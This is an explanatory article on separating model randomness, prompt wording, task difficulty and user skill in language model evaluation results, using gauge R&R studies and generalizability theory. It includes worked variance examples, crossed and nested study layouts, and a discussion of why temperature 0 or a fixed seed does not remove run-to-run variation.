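# How to separate model randomness, prompt wording and user skill in AI evaluation results

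## Why the same model gets different scores

An evaluation of a language model is a measurement. Someone gives the model a set of tasks, a scorer turns each output into a number, and the evaluator reports a summary such as the percentage of tasks solved. A second evaluation of the same model often produces a different percentage, and the percentage alone doesn't explain why. Factories have the same problem with micrometers and thickness gauges. Engineers there run a standard experiment called a gauge repeatability and reproducibility (gauge R&R) study to find out how much of the disagreement comes from the instrument and how much from the people who use it. With some changes, the experiment also works for language models.

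### Two teams and one model

In an invented example, two teams at a company test the same model on the same 50 tasks. Each task is a folder of invoices and a question about the amount owed, with the correct figure in an answer key. The first team reports that the model got 31 tasks right (62%), and the second reports 37 (74%).

Chance alone could produce this gap between the teams. Suppose the model has a 68% chance of solving each task on each run. Two runs through all 50 tasks, by the same person with the same prompts, would then differ by six tasks or more a little under one time in four. Giving every task the same odds produces the most variation between runs that is possible with an average score of 68%. If the model instead always solves the same 34 tasks and always fails the other 16, every run scores 68%, and the gap needs some other explanation.

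The prompts might explain the difference in scores. Perhaps both teams gave the model the same question and invoices, but the first team put the question before the invoices and the second put it after them, and the model overlooked a discount in six of the folders when the question came first. The difference might instead come from the users. A bookkeeper on the second team might have noticed that six totals looked too high, told the model to check them, and got the right figures on the second attempt, while the first team accepted the model's first answers.

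Any of these explanations, alone or combined, could produce the two percentages. Telling the explanations apart requires collecting more scores while systematically varying the run, the prompt wording and the user.

Model rankings are unstable too. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, opens with ten models whose order on a benchmark changes overnight, although nobody has altered them. The chapter traces most such variability to four causes: prompt format, random sampling, disagreement among graders, and the choice of benchmark questions. User skill is not on the list. An automated benchmark usually has no user, so differences in skill show up only when people take part in the test.

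### How a model produces its text

A language model writes one token, which is a word or a piece of a word, at a time. At each step, the model uses the prompt and everything it has written so far to compute a number for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts those numbers into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. The output ends when the software draws a token that marks the end or the text reaches a length limit.

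Temperature is a setting that controls how adventurous the draw is. The software divides each token's number z by the temperature T before it converts the numbers into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at temperature 1, those become about 78%, 20% and 2% at temperature 0.5, so the most probable token is chosen more often. At temperature 2 they become about 47%, 33% and 19%. Temperature 0 is a special case in which the software takes the most probable token instead of sampling. Even then, two runs can produce different output, because small differences in how the servers carry out the arithmetic can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first.

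One different token early on can change much of the response, since every later step builds on it. A model that begins by adding up the invoices may take a different route from one that begins by listing the discounts. Whether the score also changes depends on the task. According to a Stanford AIMS Lab chapter, most models answer right-or-wrong questions the same way on each run, while summaries, code and essays can earn different scores from one run to the next. Models also respond differently to different prompt formats even at temperature 0, according to the same chapter, so lowering the temperature does not remove the effect of the prompt.

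Here, a prompt is all the text that goes into the model, including instructions, question and attached documents. A task is one question or piece of work with an outcome to score (benchmark papers say "item"), and many different prompts can put the same task to the model. A scorer is the answer key, person or other model that turns an output into a number. Scorers also add variation, because two people may grade the same essay differently and a strict answer key may reject a correct total over a stray currency sign.

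In a simulation by Stanford AIMS Lab, disagreement among graders was the largest source of variation that an evaluator could fix, while the effects of prompts and questions largely canceled out across models on a long, fixed benchmark. This result applies to comparisons between models and depends on how much variation was built into the simulation. If a new prompt wording raises every model's score by ten points, the ranking doesn't change, but a team that reports only one model's score will report 72% instead of 62%.

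### Variance and how it divides

Variance measures how widely a set of numbers spreads. It is the average of their squared distances from the mean. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which brings the result back to the original units, here percentage points. When unrelated causes contribute to a score, the variance of the score is the sum of the variances that the causes produce. Standard deviations do not add in this way, so analysts work with variances.

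For example, suppose two users each run the model through the whole test twice. The first user scores 60% and 64%, and the second scores 72% and 76%. The mean of the four scores is 68%, the scores differ from it by −8, −4, 4 and 8 points, and the average of the squared differences is 40.

Now split the calculation by user. The first user's average is 62 and each of that user's scores lies 2 points from it, so the variance within the first user is 4. The second user's average is 74, and the variance is again 4. The two averages each lie 6 points from 68, so the variance between users is 36. Between users and within users together make 36 + 4 = 40, the total. This is the law of total variance, which in symbols reads

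Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | U]) + E[Var(Y | U)]

where Y is the score, U the user and E an average. The first term is the variance of the users' averages, and the second is the average of the variances within users. In standard deviations the same split is 6 and 2 against a total of about 6.3, which shows why nobody adds those.

A variance component is the part of the total variance that comes from one source, such as users. The 36 in the example is close to the component for users but somewhat too large, because each user's average comes from only two runs and random variation between runs adds a little to the difference between the averages. Stanford AIMS Lab describes the same problem in estimates of how much models differ in ability. Noisy estimates spread out more than the true abilities do, and the analyst has to subtract the excess.

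Two sources of variation can also combine to produce an effect that neither produces alone. Suppose two users each do two tasks, and each score is averaged over many runs so that luck hardly matters. On a short invoice, the first user gets 70% and the second 74%. On a long spreadsheet, the first gets 54% and the second 74%. The users' averages are again 62% and 74%, which are 12 points apart, but the gap is 4 points on the invoice and 20 on the spreadsheet. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one source depends on the other. The variance of the four scores is 68, of which 36 comes from users, 16 from tasks and 16 from the interaction.

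A large user component is a reason to give the weaker users general training, while a large interaction is a reason to offer help with spreadsheets. The analyst needs repeated runs of each combination to tell the interaction from luck, because an odd score on the spreadsheet might come out differently the next time.

### The classical gauge R&R study

A factory gauge study uses the same division. The gauge is the measuring device, such as a micrometer; the parts are the items measured, such as gaskets; and the operators are the people who measure them.

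1. The engineer picks the parts. JMP's *About the Gauge R&R Method* (2026), from the documentation of a statistics program, calls for a random sample over the whole range of sizes that the process turns out.
2. The engineer picks several operators. The handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, admits only people with training and experience on the gauge, and asks for a random sample of them if the study is to represent a large pool.
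3. Every operator measures every part several times, in random order and without sight of earlier readings.
4. An analyst divides the variation in the readings among its sources.

For the fourth step, Minitab's *Gage R&R Study (Crossed)*, a white paper from another maker of statistics software, writes each reading as a sum of five terms: an overall mean, an effect of the part, an effect of the operator, an effect of that operator on that part, and an error that is new with each repeat. Four of the terms vary, and so

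total variance = parts + operators + operator-by-part + repeats

Each source of variation appears differently in the data. Differences among one operator's readings of the same part reflect repeat error. If an operator reads high on average across all parts, that adds to the operator component. Differences between parts appear in their averages across all operators. Any remaining differences among the averages for each operator and part, beyond what repeat error would produce, belong to the interaction between operator and part.

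Engineers have older names for these quantities. Variation among repeats is equipment variation, or repeatability. Variation due to the operator is appraiser variation, or reproducibility, in which JMP includes the operator-by-part interaction. Repeatability and reproducibility together make up gauge R&R, the variation due to measuring. Adding part variation, the differences among the parts, gives the total variation.

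According to SAS's *Terminology*, the "operator" in the study can be any condition that affects the readings, such as a set-up procedure on an automated line. In an example from JMP's *Measurement Systems Analysis*, an automated tool measures a single part in quick bursts of three, twice a day on five days, and the analyst estimates reproducibility from the differences between bursts and between days.

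The words "repeatability" and "reproducibility" can mislead because their meanings depend on which conditions vary. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, defines a *repeatability condition of measurement* as one in which the procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location stay the same and the measurements are repeated within a short time. Under a reproducibility condition, the locations, operators and measuring systems differ, and JCGM adds that a specification should list what changed and what did not, as far as is practical. In its plan for studying variation over time, NIST uses "reproducibility" for day-to-day differences with one operator, which is a different quantity from JMP's. Readers therefore can't tell what an AI team means by "reproducible" unless the team lists what it changed.

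The usual guideline for a gauge study, according to Minitab, is 10 parts, 2 or 3 operators and 2 or 3 repeats. Minitab tested how precise the resulting estimates are. With 10 parts, 3 operators and 2 repeats, the estimated standard deviation for repeatability falls within about 20% of the true value nine times in ten. The estimate for parts is much less precise, falling between 61% and 137% of the true value in nine out of ten simulated studies. Two or three operators are too few to estimate the differences between operators precisely. Minitab considers this acceptable when parts differ far more than operators do, as in many factories. Evaluators can't assume the same of people using a language model, because the differences between users may be what they are trying to measure.

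Gauge R&R studies also don't measure errors that are the same every time. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but wrong. If the answer key in the invoice test has three wrong totals, that lowers every score by the same amount, whatever the user or run, and doesn't show up in any variance component. To find such errors, JMP advises measuring something whose true value is known and comparing the results with that value.

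### The same arithmetic for tests and raters

Educational psychologists came to this method from a different problem, the reliability of exam marks. A pupil's mark on an essay depends on the pupil, the question and the marker, and examiners wanted to know how much the mark would change with other questions and markers. Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser introduced generalizability theory in 1963 to answer that. Cronbach and colleagues published a book-length account in 1972, and Robert Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2001) is a later standard treatment. The theory treats the questions and markers in an exam as a sample from all those the examiners might have used. It calls each such source of variation a facet, and estimates a variance component for every facet and every interaction.

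The calculation is the same as in the gauge study, but with more terms. For models that answer questions and raters who grade the answers, Stanford AIMS Lab lists seven components: model, question, rater, the three pairings of these, and the three-way combination. Generalizability theory adds a second stage, in which the analyst uses the components to predict how precise a study with more raters or more questions would be. This is useful for AI evaluation because adding users costs much more than adding runs.

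Engineers use a gauge to learn about the parts it measures. In an evaluation of one model, the model takes the place of the gauge, users take the place of operators, and tasks take the place of parts, but the evaluator wants to learn about the model. The arithmetic is the same, but the percentage rules that factories use to accept or reject a gauge do not carry over unchanged.

| Factory study | Model evaluation | Factory name for the variation |
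|---|---|---|
| Gauge | Model | (one gauge in the standard study) |
| Part | Task | Part variation |
| Operator | User | Appraiser variation, reproducibility |
| Operator-by-part | User-by-task | Interaction, within appraiser variation in JMP's scheme |
| Repeat reading | Run | Equipment variation, repeatability |
| No counterpart | Wording | None |

A user's repeated runs of a task correspond only loosely to an operator's repeated measurements of a gasket, because the user remembers the answer after solving the task once, while the operator can measure the gasket again without knowing which one it is.

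The larger gap is that the standard study has no place for wording. Its two factors are operator and part, since a micrometer's reading doesn't depend on how a request is phrased. But engineers can add a factor. The trade journal Quality Magazine describes an "expanded" study of the coating on silicon wafers, in which three operators measured five wafers twice on each of three gauges, for 90 readings. The gauges' averages ranged from 111 to 123 microns, but the differences varied by wafer. The gauges broadly agreed on two wafers, and one gauge read far too high on two others. A model evaluation can include wording in the same way, as a third factor with its own interactions.

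Leaving out the third factor can hide a large source of variation. Quality Magazine also describes an electronics manufacturer with three production lines, each with a gauge that had passed its own R&R study. When the quality manager studied all three gauges together, measurement variation took up 79% of the tolerance, the range within which a part counts as good, because each gauge followed a different standard. A team that tests its model with one fixed prompt is like one of those production lines. Its runs may agree closely, and so may its users, while another team using a different prompt scores 12 points higher.

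## Choosing the claim and laying out the study

A team has to decide what claim it wants to make before it adds prompt wordings and users to its test. What counts as error depends on the claim, so the same scores can support one claim well and another badly.

### Three claims from the same scores

Suppose six employees each use model A on some invoice folders and model B on others. Each score below is an average over so many folders that chance hardly affects it.

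| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | User 4 | User 5 | User 6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 52% | 60% | 66% | 72% | 78% | 86% | 69% |
| Model B | 50% | 54% | 64% | 66% | 74% | 82% | 65% |

*Model A beats model B for the average user.* Everyone did better with A, by 4 points on average. The employees' scores differ by more than 30 points, but those differences cancel when the analyst subtracts each person's score with B from the same person's score with A. Only the variation in that gap remains, which gives the average a 95% margin of error of about 2 points either way. If twelve different people had produced the same scores, six with each model, the margin would be about 16 points and the team couldn't tell which model was better. For this claim, differences between users are error, and a good layout removes as much of that error as possible.

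*The product works for nearly every user.* Say the company counts the product as working for anyone who gets at least 60% of the folders right. With model A, five of the six employees reach 60%, and user 1 falls well short. Neither the mean of 69% nor the comparison with model B can show this, because the claim is about differences between users. Six people are far too few to test it, since five out of six is compatible with a true share anywhere from 36% to over 99%.

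*Training users would raise results.* The spread between users shows how much room there is for improvement. If training brought the three weakest users up to 72%, the mean with model A would rise from 69% to about 75%. But the spread doesn't show that training would do this, because the weaker users may know less about invoices rather than less about the model. To find out, the team has to train a randomly chosen group and compare it with the rest. In that trial, some of the differences between users again count as error, because the trained group may happen to contain the better users.

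*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a template for such claims, with blanks for the population and task, the condition people were assigned to, the size of the change with its confidence interval, the comparison, the period, and the scope beyond which the claim needs more evidence. A team that can't fill in a blank is probably claiming too much.

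In real data, the choice of claim greatly affects how reliable a ranking is. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analyzed results from AI agents, each made up of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and turns its output into actions. It computed how well a ranking would hold up under new conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete agents scored between 0.935 and 0.994, depending on the benchmark, while rankings of the underlying models, from the same data, scored between 0.148 and 0.841. If a model works unusually well with one scaffold, that advantage matters to a buyer who will get exactly that pair, but it counts as error for someone who wants to know which model is better in general.

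### Random and fixed factors

A factor is random if the levels in the study stand for a wider population, and fixed if only those levels are of interest. One way to decide is to imagine repeating the study. Users are a random factor if the team would recruit new ones, and models are a fixed factor if the team would test the same two again.

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) treats test items and prompt wordings as random, because the result should hold for others the evaluator might have drawn. He treats models as fixed because evaluators usually pick them on purpose, and temperature as fixed because he regards it as something like a dose. A study can also have both fixed and random factors within the same material. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability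 Theory* (2025) treats the two types of writing task as fixed, because every form of the exam includes both, but treats the individual tasks within each type as random.

Treating a factor as fixed when the claim extends beyond the cases tested makes results look more certain than they are. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) describe this problem in psychology in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*. A memory researcher averages each participant's results over a word list and runs a standard test on the averages. The test accounts for variation between participants but not between words, so the researcher finds "significant" effects too often, and some of them disappear with a new list.

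The same thing can happen in AI studies. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which people received ready-made AI advice on three tasks. On the questions used, people with AI advice had outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. When Riedl and Weidmann treated the questions as a random sample, that result held for the two tasks that involved judging the sentiment of texts, but not for the third, which used logical reasoning questions from the law school admission test.

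In the invoice study, the model is fixed, while users and runs are random. Tasks are random if the team wants to draw conclusions about future invoices. Wordings are random if employees will write their own prompts, and fixed if the product will always send the same one.

### Accuracy on these questions and on questions like them

"Accuracy" has different meanings depending on whether tasks are treated as fixed or random. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set.

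The invoice test shows how far the two can differ. The model that solves the same 34 of the 50 folders on every run has a benchmark accuracy of exactly 68%. Its generalized accuracy is much less certain. Another 50 folders might contain more of the hard ones, and the standard error from drawing 50 folders at random is

√(0.68 × 0.32 / 50) ≈ 0.066

or 6.6 percentage points, for a 95% interval of roughly 55% to 81%.

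Suppose a second model has a 68% chance of success on every folder. Its expected score is the same for any set of folders, but its actual score varies between runs, and the standard error of a single run is again 6.6 points. The usual formula gives the same answer for both models because it combines the variation from the choice of questions with the variation between runs. It therefore suits generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, it is right for the second model but gives a standard error that is far too large for the first.

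Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks and found the same pattern. According to *New Report*, NIST's web page announcing the publication, intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for the selection of questions. As a result, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The simple formula also gave much wider intervals for benchmark accuracy than necessary.

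The page also describes two tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. One consists of word problems about small tables of data, and the other asks whether logical arguments are valid. On the table problems, the models' results varied less when the same question was repeated, but more from question to question. The reverse was true for the logical arguments. Repeating the runs would therefore improve the precision of the logic score more than that of the table score, which depends more on which questions the benchmark happens to contain.

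Which kind of accuracy to report depends on how the result will be used. Benchmark accuracy is right for a team that reruns one fixed test before each software release to check that nothing broke. If a team is telling customers how often the product reads invoices correctly, it needs generalized accuracy, with the wider interval.

### Relative and absolute error

Some variation changes how the things being measured compare with one another, and some raises or lowers all their scores together. Generalizability theory has a separate error figure for each kind. Both figures depend on the object of measurement, which is whatever the scores are meant to tell apart, such as models or users.

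Relative error variance, written σ²(δ), adds up the components that can change the order of the objects. Absolute error variance, σ²(Δ), also includes the components that shift every object equally. Each has a coefficient that runs from 0 to 1:

generalizability coefficient: Eρ² = σ²(object) / [σ²(object) + σ²(δ)]

dependability coefficient: Φ = σ²(object) / [σ²(object) + σ²(Δ)]

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, works through an example with simulated data. Three language models grade 120 short texts by learners of English, using four wordings of the same instructions, with five runs of each combination. The texts are the objects, and their variance is 1.089. Four components can change the order of the texts:

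- text-by-wording, 0.052
- text-by-model, 0.154
- text-by-wording-by-model, 0.072
- run, 0.108

Their sum, 0.386, is the relative error of a single grade, so Eρ² = 1.089 / 1.475 = 0.74. Some wordings and models are also stricter than others, which lowers every text's grade by the same amount. Those components add 0.139 to the error, so Φ = 1.089 / 1.614 = 0.67. Eρ² is enough for ranking the learners, but applying a pass mark requires Φ.

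Averaging over all four wordings and all three models, with one run of each, raises Eρ² to 0.93. Treating the three models as fixed raises it to 0.98 with no new data, because disagreement among the models about particular texts then counts as part of what the panel measures. Kishore accepts the higher figure only for the narrower claim about what these three models judge, not what any capable model would. The narrower claim is also more practical, because three models provide very little information about a population of models. The confidence interval for the variance in their strictness runs from 0.02 to 4.1.

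In the invoice study, "A beats B" is a relative claim. If both models get the same tasks, users and wordings, a hard set of folders lowers both scores and doesn't affect the gap. Hardy and colleagues point out that the effect cancels only if the things being compared share the same conditions in the same proportions, which is why twelve separate users produced such a wide margin. "At least 60% for nearly every user" is an absolute claim. A hard set of folders doesn't change the users' ranking but can push half of them below 60%.

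### The full model

With tasks, users, wordings and runs all in play, the score of one run is a sum of nine terms:

score = mean + task + user + wording + task×user + task×wording + user×wording + task×user×wording + run

or, in symbols,

Y = μ + T + U + W + TU + TW + UW + TUW + R

The mean μ is a constant. Each of the other terms is a deviation that averages zero. In the invoice test they would look like this:

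- **Task (T):** a folder of blurred scans is hard for everyone.
- **User (U):** one employee checks every total and does better on all folders.
- **Wording (W):** putting the question after the invoices helps on average.
- **Task×user (TU):** an employee does well except on long spreadsheets.
- **Task×wording (TW):** a reminder about discounts helps only where there are discounts.
- **User×wording (UW):** a prompt that makes the model show its steps helps only the employees who read them.
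- **Task×user×wording (TUW):** the steps help those employees only on folders with several currencies.
- **Run (R):** the same person and prompt get a different result the next time.

If the factors are random and the terms are unrelated, the variances add up:

σ²(Y) = σ²(T) + σ²(U) + σ²(W) + σ²(TU) + σ²(TW) + σ²(UW) + σ²(TUW) + σ²(R)

When a score is either right or wrong, analysts often add the terms on the log-odds scale (the logarithm of the odds of success), as Hardy and colleagues do. This keeps the predicted chance of success between 0 and 100%.

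Other studies use the same kind of equation with different factors. Messing's version has no term for users but includes fixed terms for model and temperature. It gives each pairwise interaction its own term and combines interactions among three or more factors into a single remainder, separate from the run term. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, compared models' ratings of school lessons with how much the pupils learned. They divided the error in the ratings among transcripts, rating criteria, models and prompts. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the error, so trying other models and prompts would have left most of it in place.

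The equation has eight components, but not every study can estimate them all. For example, an experiment in which every user pastes in every fixed wording and copies out the answers can't measure user skill, because the model receives the same text whoever sends it. Users make a difference when they choose the words, reply to the answer or decide whether to accept it, and a strict script prevents all three.

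### Crossed and nested layouts

Two factors are crossed if every level of one is combined with every level of the other, as when every user does every task. One factor is nested in another if each of its levels occurs within only one level of the other. For example, tasks are nested in users if no two users get the same task. Nesting and missing repeats both cause confounding, which means that two components contribute to the same differences in the data and no calculation can separate them.

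Suppose a team runs each of ten wordings once on the 50 folders and compares the overall success rates. If every folder has a 68% chance of success whatever the wording, those rates will still have a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points, and the best and worst of the ten will typically be about 20 points apart. Someone who sees only the overall rates could easily conclude that wording matters a great deal. Folder-by-folder results help because the analyst can check whether a wording's advantage is larger than the variation across folders would produce by chance. But without repeated runs, the analyst still can't separate the wording-by-task interaction (some wordings working better on some folders) from run-to-run randomness.

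The same problem affects users. Stanford AIMS Lab simulated tests with one attempt per question and found that the estimated interaction was far too large. The estimate approached the true value only with repeated attempts. Riedl and Weidmann had this problem in their main data, where people answered each question once with the AI. They couldn't estimate how individual users interacted with individual questions, so they tested for a simpler pattern, in which some users gained more than others on harder questions, and found no sign of it.

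**Wordings within tasks.** Wordings are crossed with tasks only if each wording is a template that the team can fill with the material for any task. If the team instead writes five paraphrases of each question separately, paraphrase 3 of one question doesn't correspond to paraphrase 3 of another. The study can then measure how much rewording a question affects the results, but not whether any style of wording is better overall.

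**Free use.** When people write their own prompts, wordings are nested within users. An employee's habit of putting the question first affects all of that person's scores, so it becomes part of the user component. A choice of words made for only one folder becomes part of the user-by-task interaction, along with the model's randomness on that run. The user component reflects real differences between people, but it combines their phrasing, checking and knowledge of invoices.

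**One user per task.** If a company gives each of 50 employees a different folder, a wrong total could come from a hard folder, a weak user, a bad prompt or an unlucky run, and the analyst can report only an average. If each employee gets five folders that no one else gets, the analyst can estimate how much users differ. But task difficulty is still mixed with the user-by-task interaction, and some employees will look weak only because they got hard folders.

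### A layout in two parts

A workable study has two parts, one with fixed prompt wordings and one in which people use the model freely, because fixed wordings leave out what users do and free use hides the effect of wording. Both parts use the same tasks and the same model. The numbers here are only illustrative.

**Part A** has no human participants. The team writes six prompt templates and runs each of 20 tasks through every template five times, for a total of 600 calls. Because every task is paired with every template and each pair is repeated, the analyst can separately estimate the task, wording, task-by-wording and run components of the variance.

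In **Part B**, 12 users each do all 20 tasks, for a total of 240 live sessions. They write prompts in their own words, can reply to the model and correct it, and submit a final answer for each task. Afterward, the team replays each session's opening prompt to the model five more times without the user, for another 1,200 calls.

The replays provide independent runs, which the live sessions can't, because users remember the folders they have already done. Replays are less informative from the user's second message on, because that message responded to an answer the model may not give again.

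| Component | Part A: templates, no people | Part B: live sessions | Part B: replayed opening prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wording | Yes, for the team's templates | Mixed with user | Only as each user's habits of phrasing |
| Task-by-wording | Yes | Mixed with user-by-task | Mixed with user-by-task |
| Run | Yes | Mixed with user-by-task | Yes, for the users' own prompts |
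| User | No | Yes, including habits of phrasing | Only the part due to phrasing |
| User-by-task | No | Mixed with run and one-off phrasing | Only the part due to phrasing |
| User-by-wording | No | No | No |

The analyst can combine the columns by subtracting the run variance measured in the replays from the live-session variance, which includes both the user-by-task interaction and run-to-run variation. This assumes that runs vary as much in live sessions as in replays. That is doubtful if users catch the model's mistakes, since a user who always catches them removes much of the effect of a bad run.

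No column covers the user-by-wording interaction, such as whether a template helps beginners more than experts. To measure it, a team has to assign opening templates to users at random and then let them continue freely. To compare two models, the team runs both parts of the study on each one.

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) gives a reason to go beyond Part A, even though running Part A alone takes fewer resources. The study collected answers to 396 questions from people alone, from two models alone and from people working with a model. A model's accuracy on its own did not predict the accuracy that people reached with it.

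Before running the full study, the team can run a small pilot. Messing recommends a crossed pilot over the factors that vary in actual use, to see which contribute most of the variance. In his own applications, one or two factors usually accounted for most of it.

### Assigning users and ordering tasks

Part B needs random assignment wherever it compares conditions. If half the users get training, that half has to be chosen at random, because volunteers may already be the keener users. If each user works with two models, the tasks are randomly split between the models so that neither gets the easier folders.

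The trial guidelines list several ways a comparison can fail even after proper random assignment. People in the control group may use an AI tool on their own, trained users may pass tips to untrained colleagues, and some participants may ignore their instructions. When colleagues share an office, assigning whole teams is safer than assigning individuals. The study then has as many independent units as it has teams.

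Task order matters because people carry their experience from one task to the next. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) tested whether people's beliefs about an AI from one task affected how much they relied on it in the next. Every participant therefore did all three tasks, in random order, with an AI whose accuracy the researchers had set to 30% for finding grammar errors, 60% for planning a trip and 90% for questions about pictures. In an invoice study, an employee who has just caught a bad mistake by the model may check the next folder more carefully.

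If everyone works through the tasks in the same order, the effect of a task's position can't be separated from its difficulty. Giving each user a random order prevents this, but with few users, a balanced set of orders is more reliable. For four tasks, the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB put each task in each position once, and each task directly follows every other task exactly once. Order still adds variation, but it no longer favors particular tasks.

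Users also improve or get tired during the study. In Riedl and Weidmann's main data, people always worked alone first and with the AI second, so practice could have explained some of the gain. They used 3,056 more answers from a second condition with two phases of solo work to estimate learning and fatigue separately. The benefit of the AI remained, and the original estimate was, if anything, slightly too low.

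Without such a group, the team can begin with a few practice tasks that don't count and include each task's position in the sequence as a fixed term in the statistical model. This removes the average improvement, but differences in how fast people learn remain part of the differences between users. For a claim about experienced staff, the practice period should be long enough for scores to level off.

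### When users cannot do every task

Twenty folders may take a day, which few employees can spare. The team can instead give each user only some of the tasks, as long as the sets overlap. For example, seven users can each do three of seven tasks, in these sets: 1-2-4, 2-3-5, 3-4-6, 4-5-7, 5-6-1, 6-7-2 and 7-1-3. Three users do each task, and any two tasks occur together in exactly one set. Statisticians call this a balanced incomplete block design. The overlap lets the analyst tell whether user 1 scored badly because of hard tasks, by looking at how other users did on the same ones.

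This is impossible without overlap. If half the users do tasks 1 to 10 and the other half do tasks 11 to 20, a gap between the groups could come from the people or from the tasks. Hardy and colleagues face the same problem in agent leaderboards, where many combinations of model and scaffold are missing. Models and scaffolds that appear on several benchmarks connect the results, and 9 of the 54 models in their main dataset appear on all nine benchmarks. They warn that statistical software with built-in assumptions will still print estimates for unconnected groups, even though the data contain no evidence about the difference between them.

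The team, not the users, should decide who gets which set. Employees who pick their own folders will tend to pick ones they can handle, and the strongest may choose the hardest. Both habits hide differences in skill. People are also more likely to give up on a folder that is going badly. Leaving out unfinished folders would make weaker users look more skilled than they are, so the team should decide in advance how to score those folders.

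### Freezing the model version

A study with users can take weeks, and the model may change in that time. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through data collection for *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), and the researchers made it available to participants to keep conditions realistic. Only 11% used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results. A change could matter more in a study where early users had one version and late users had another, because part of the difference between users would then come from the difference between models.

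The trial guidelines recommend pinning the model version, which means requesting one specific release instead of whichever is newest. The system prompt, tools and temperature also need to stay the same. Kishore notes that companies update their models without notice, and advises researchers to record version identifiers and dates, keep the raw outputs and use models with downloadable weights where they can.

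The team can also spread the Part A runs over the whole period of the live sessions instead of finishing them on the first day. If the scores from the fixed templates shift partway through, something in the system has probably changed, and the team can tell which sessions came before the change and which came after. Replays should follow soon after the sessions they repeat, because if the system is updated in between, the team can't separate the effect of the update from random variation between runs.

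## Measuring run-to-run randomness

In Part A of the layout, the team sends every combination of folder and template to the model five times. Nothing under the team's control changes between those five runs, so differences among their scores belong to the run component of the variance. This component is the easiest to measure because it needs no participants, but some common shortcuts give a badly wrong figure.

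### What changes between identical runs

One cause of run-to-run variation is the random draw of each token. Evaluators often try to remove this randomness by setting the temperature to 0, but not every model allows this. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that in tests from June and July 2026, GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 rejected the setting and ran at their providers' defaults. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's R1 accepts the setting but ignores it. According to *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026), Google recommends a temperature of 1.0 for its Gemini 3 models and warns that lower values may hurt performance on complex tasks.

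The server's arithmetic can also vary at temperature 0. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the last digits of a sum. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Servers process many customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be repeatable for a given batch and still give a different result when the same request is processed in a different one.

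Thinking Machines Lab sent a large open model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses, according to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values. With software that keeps the order of additions the same for every batch, all 1,000 responses were identical. The original version of that software made the model 61.5% slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for a later version. A team can use such software on its own servers, but hosted services don't guarantee identical responses.

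Runs can produce different text and still get the same score. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), about 24% of GPT-4o mini's outputs and about 9% of Llama 3.1 8B's were distinct at temperature 0. Accuracy usually varies less, by a few percentage points according to *M-GATE* (2026), and varies most for reasoning models, where an early difference can grow over a long chain of steps. But Messing cites much larger variation in work by Yuan and colleagues, where accuracy at temperature 0 had a standard deviation of up to nine points across server setups.

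When an AI agent is tested, some of the variation between runs comes from outside the model. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists tool errors, slow or unstable web services, request limits, and retry and timeout rules. These can cause more variation than the model itself. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), 39 of one model's 100 runs ended early because the provider's servers were overloaded during a seven-hour window. Whether to count such failures depends on the claim being made. They matter to a customer who needs the product to work, but they are little evidence of the model's ability. A team that logs the reason for each failure can calculate the success rate with and without them.

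### Why a fixed seed or a low temperature hides the problem

A seed is a number that starts the software's random number generator, and the same seed always produces the same series of draws. Five runs with one seed are therefore close to five copies of one result. Suppose the model has a 68% chance of getting each of 50 folders right. If the first run gets 31 right, the other four probably will too, so the run variance looks like zero, although another seed might have given 37. Fixing the seed also works only for exactly the same model, as Wang pointed out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025). A new version assigns different probabilities to the tokens, so the same draws can pick different tokens.

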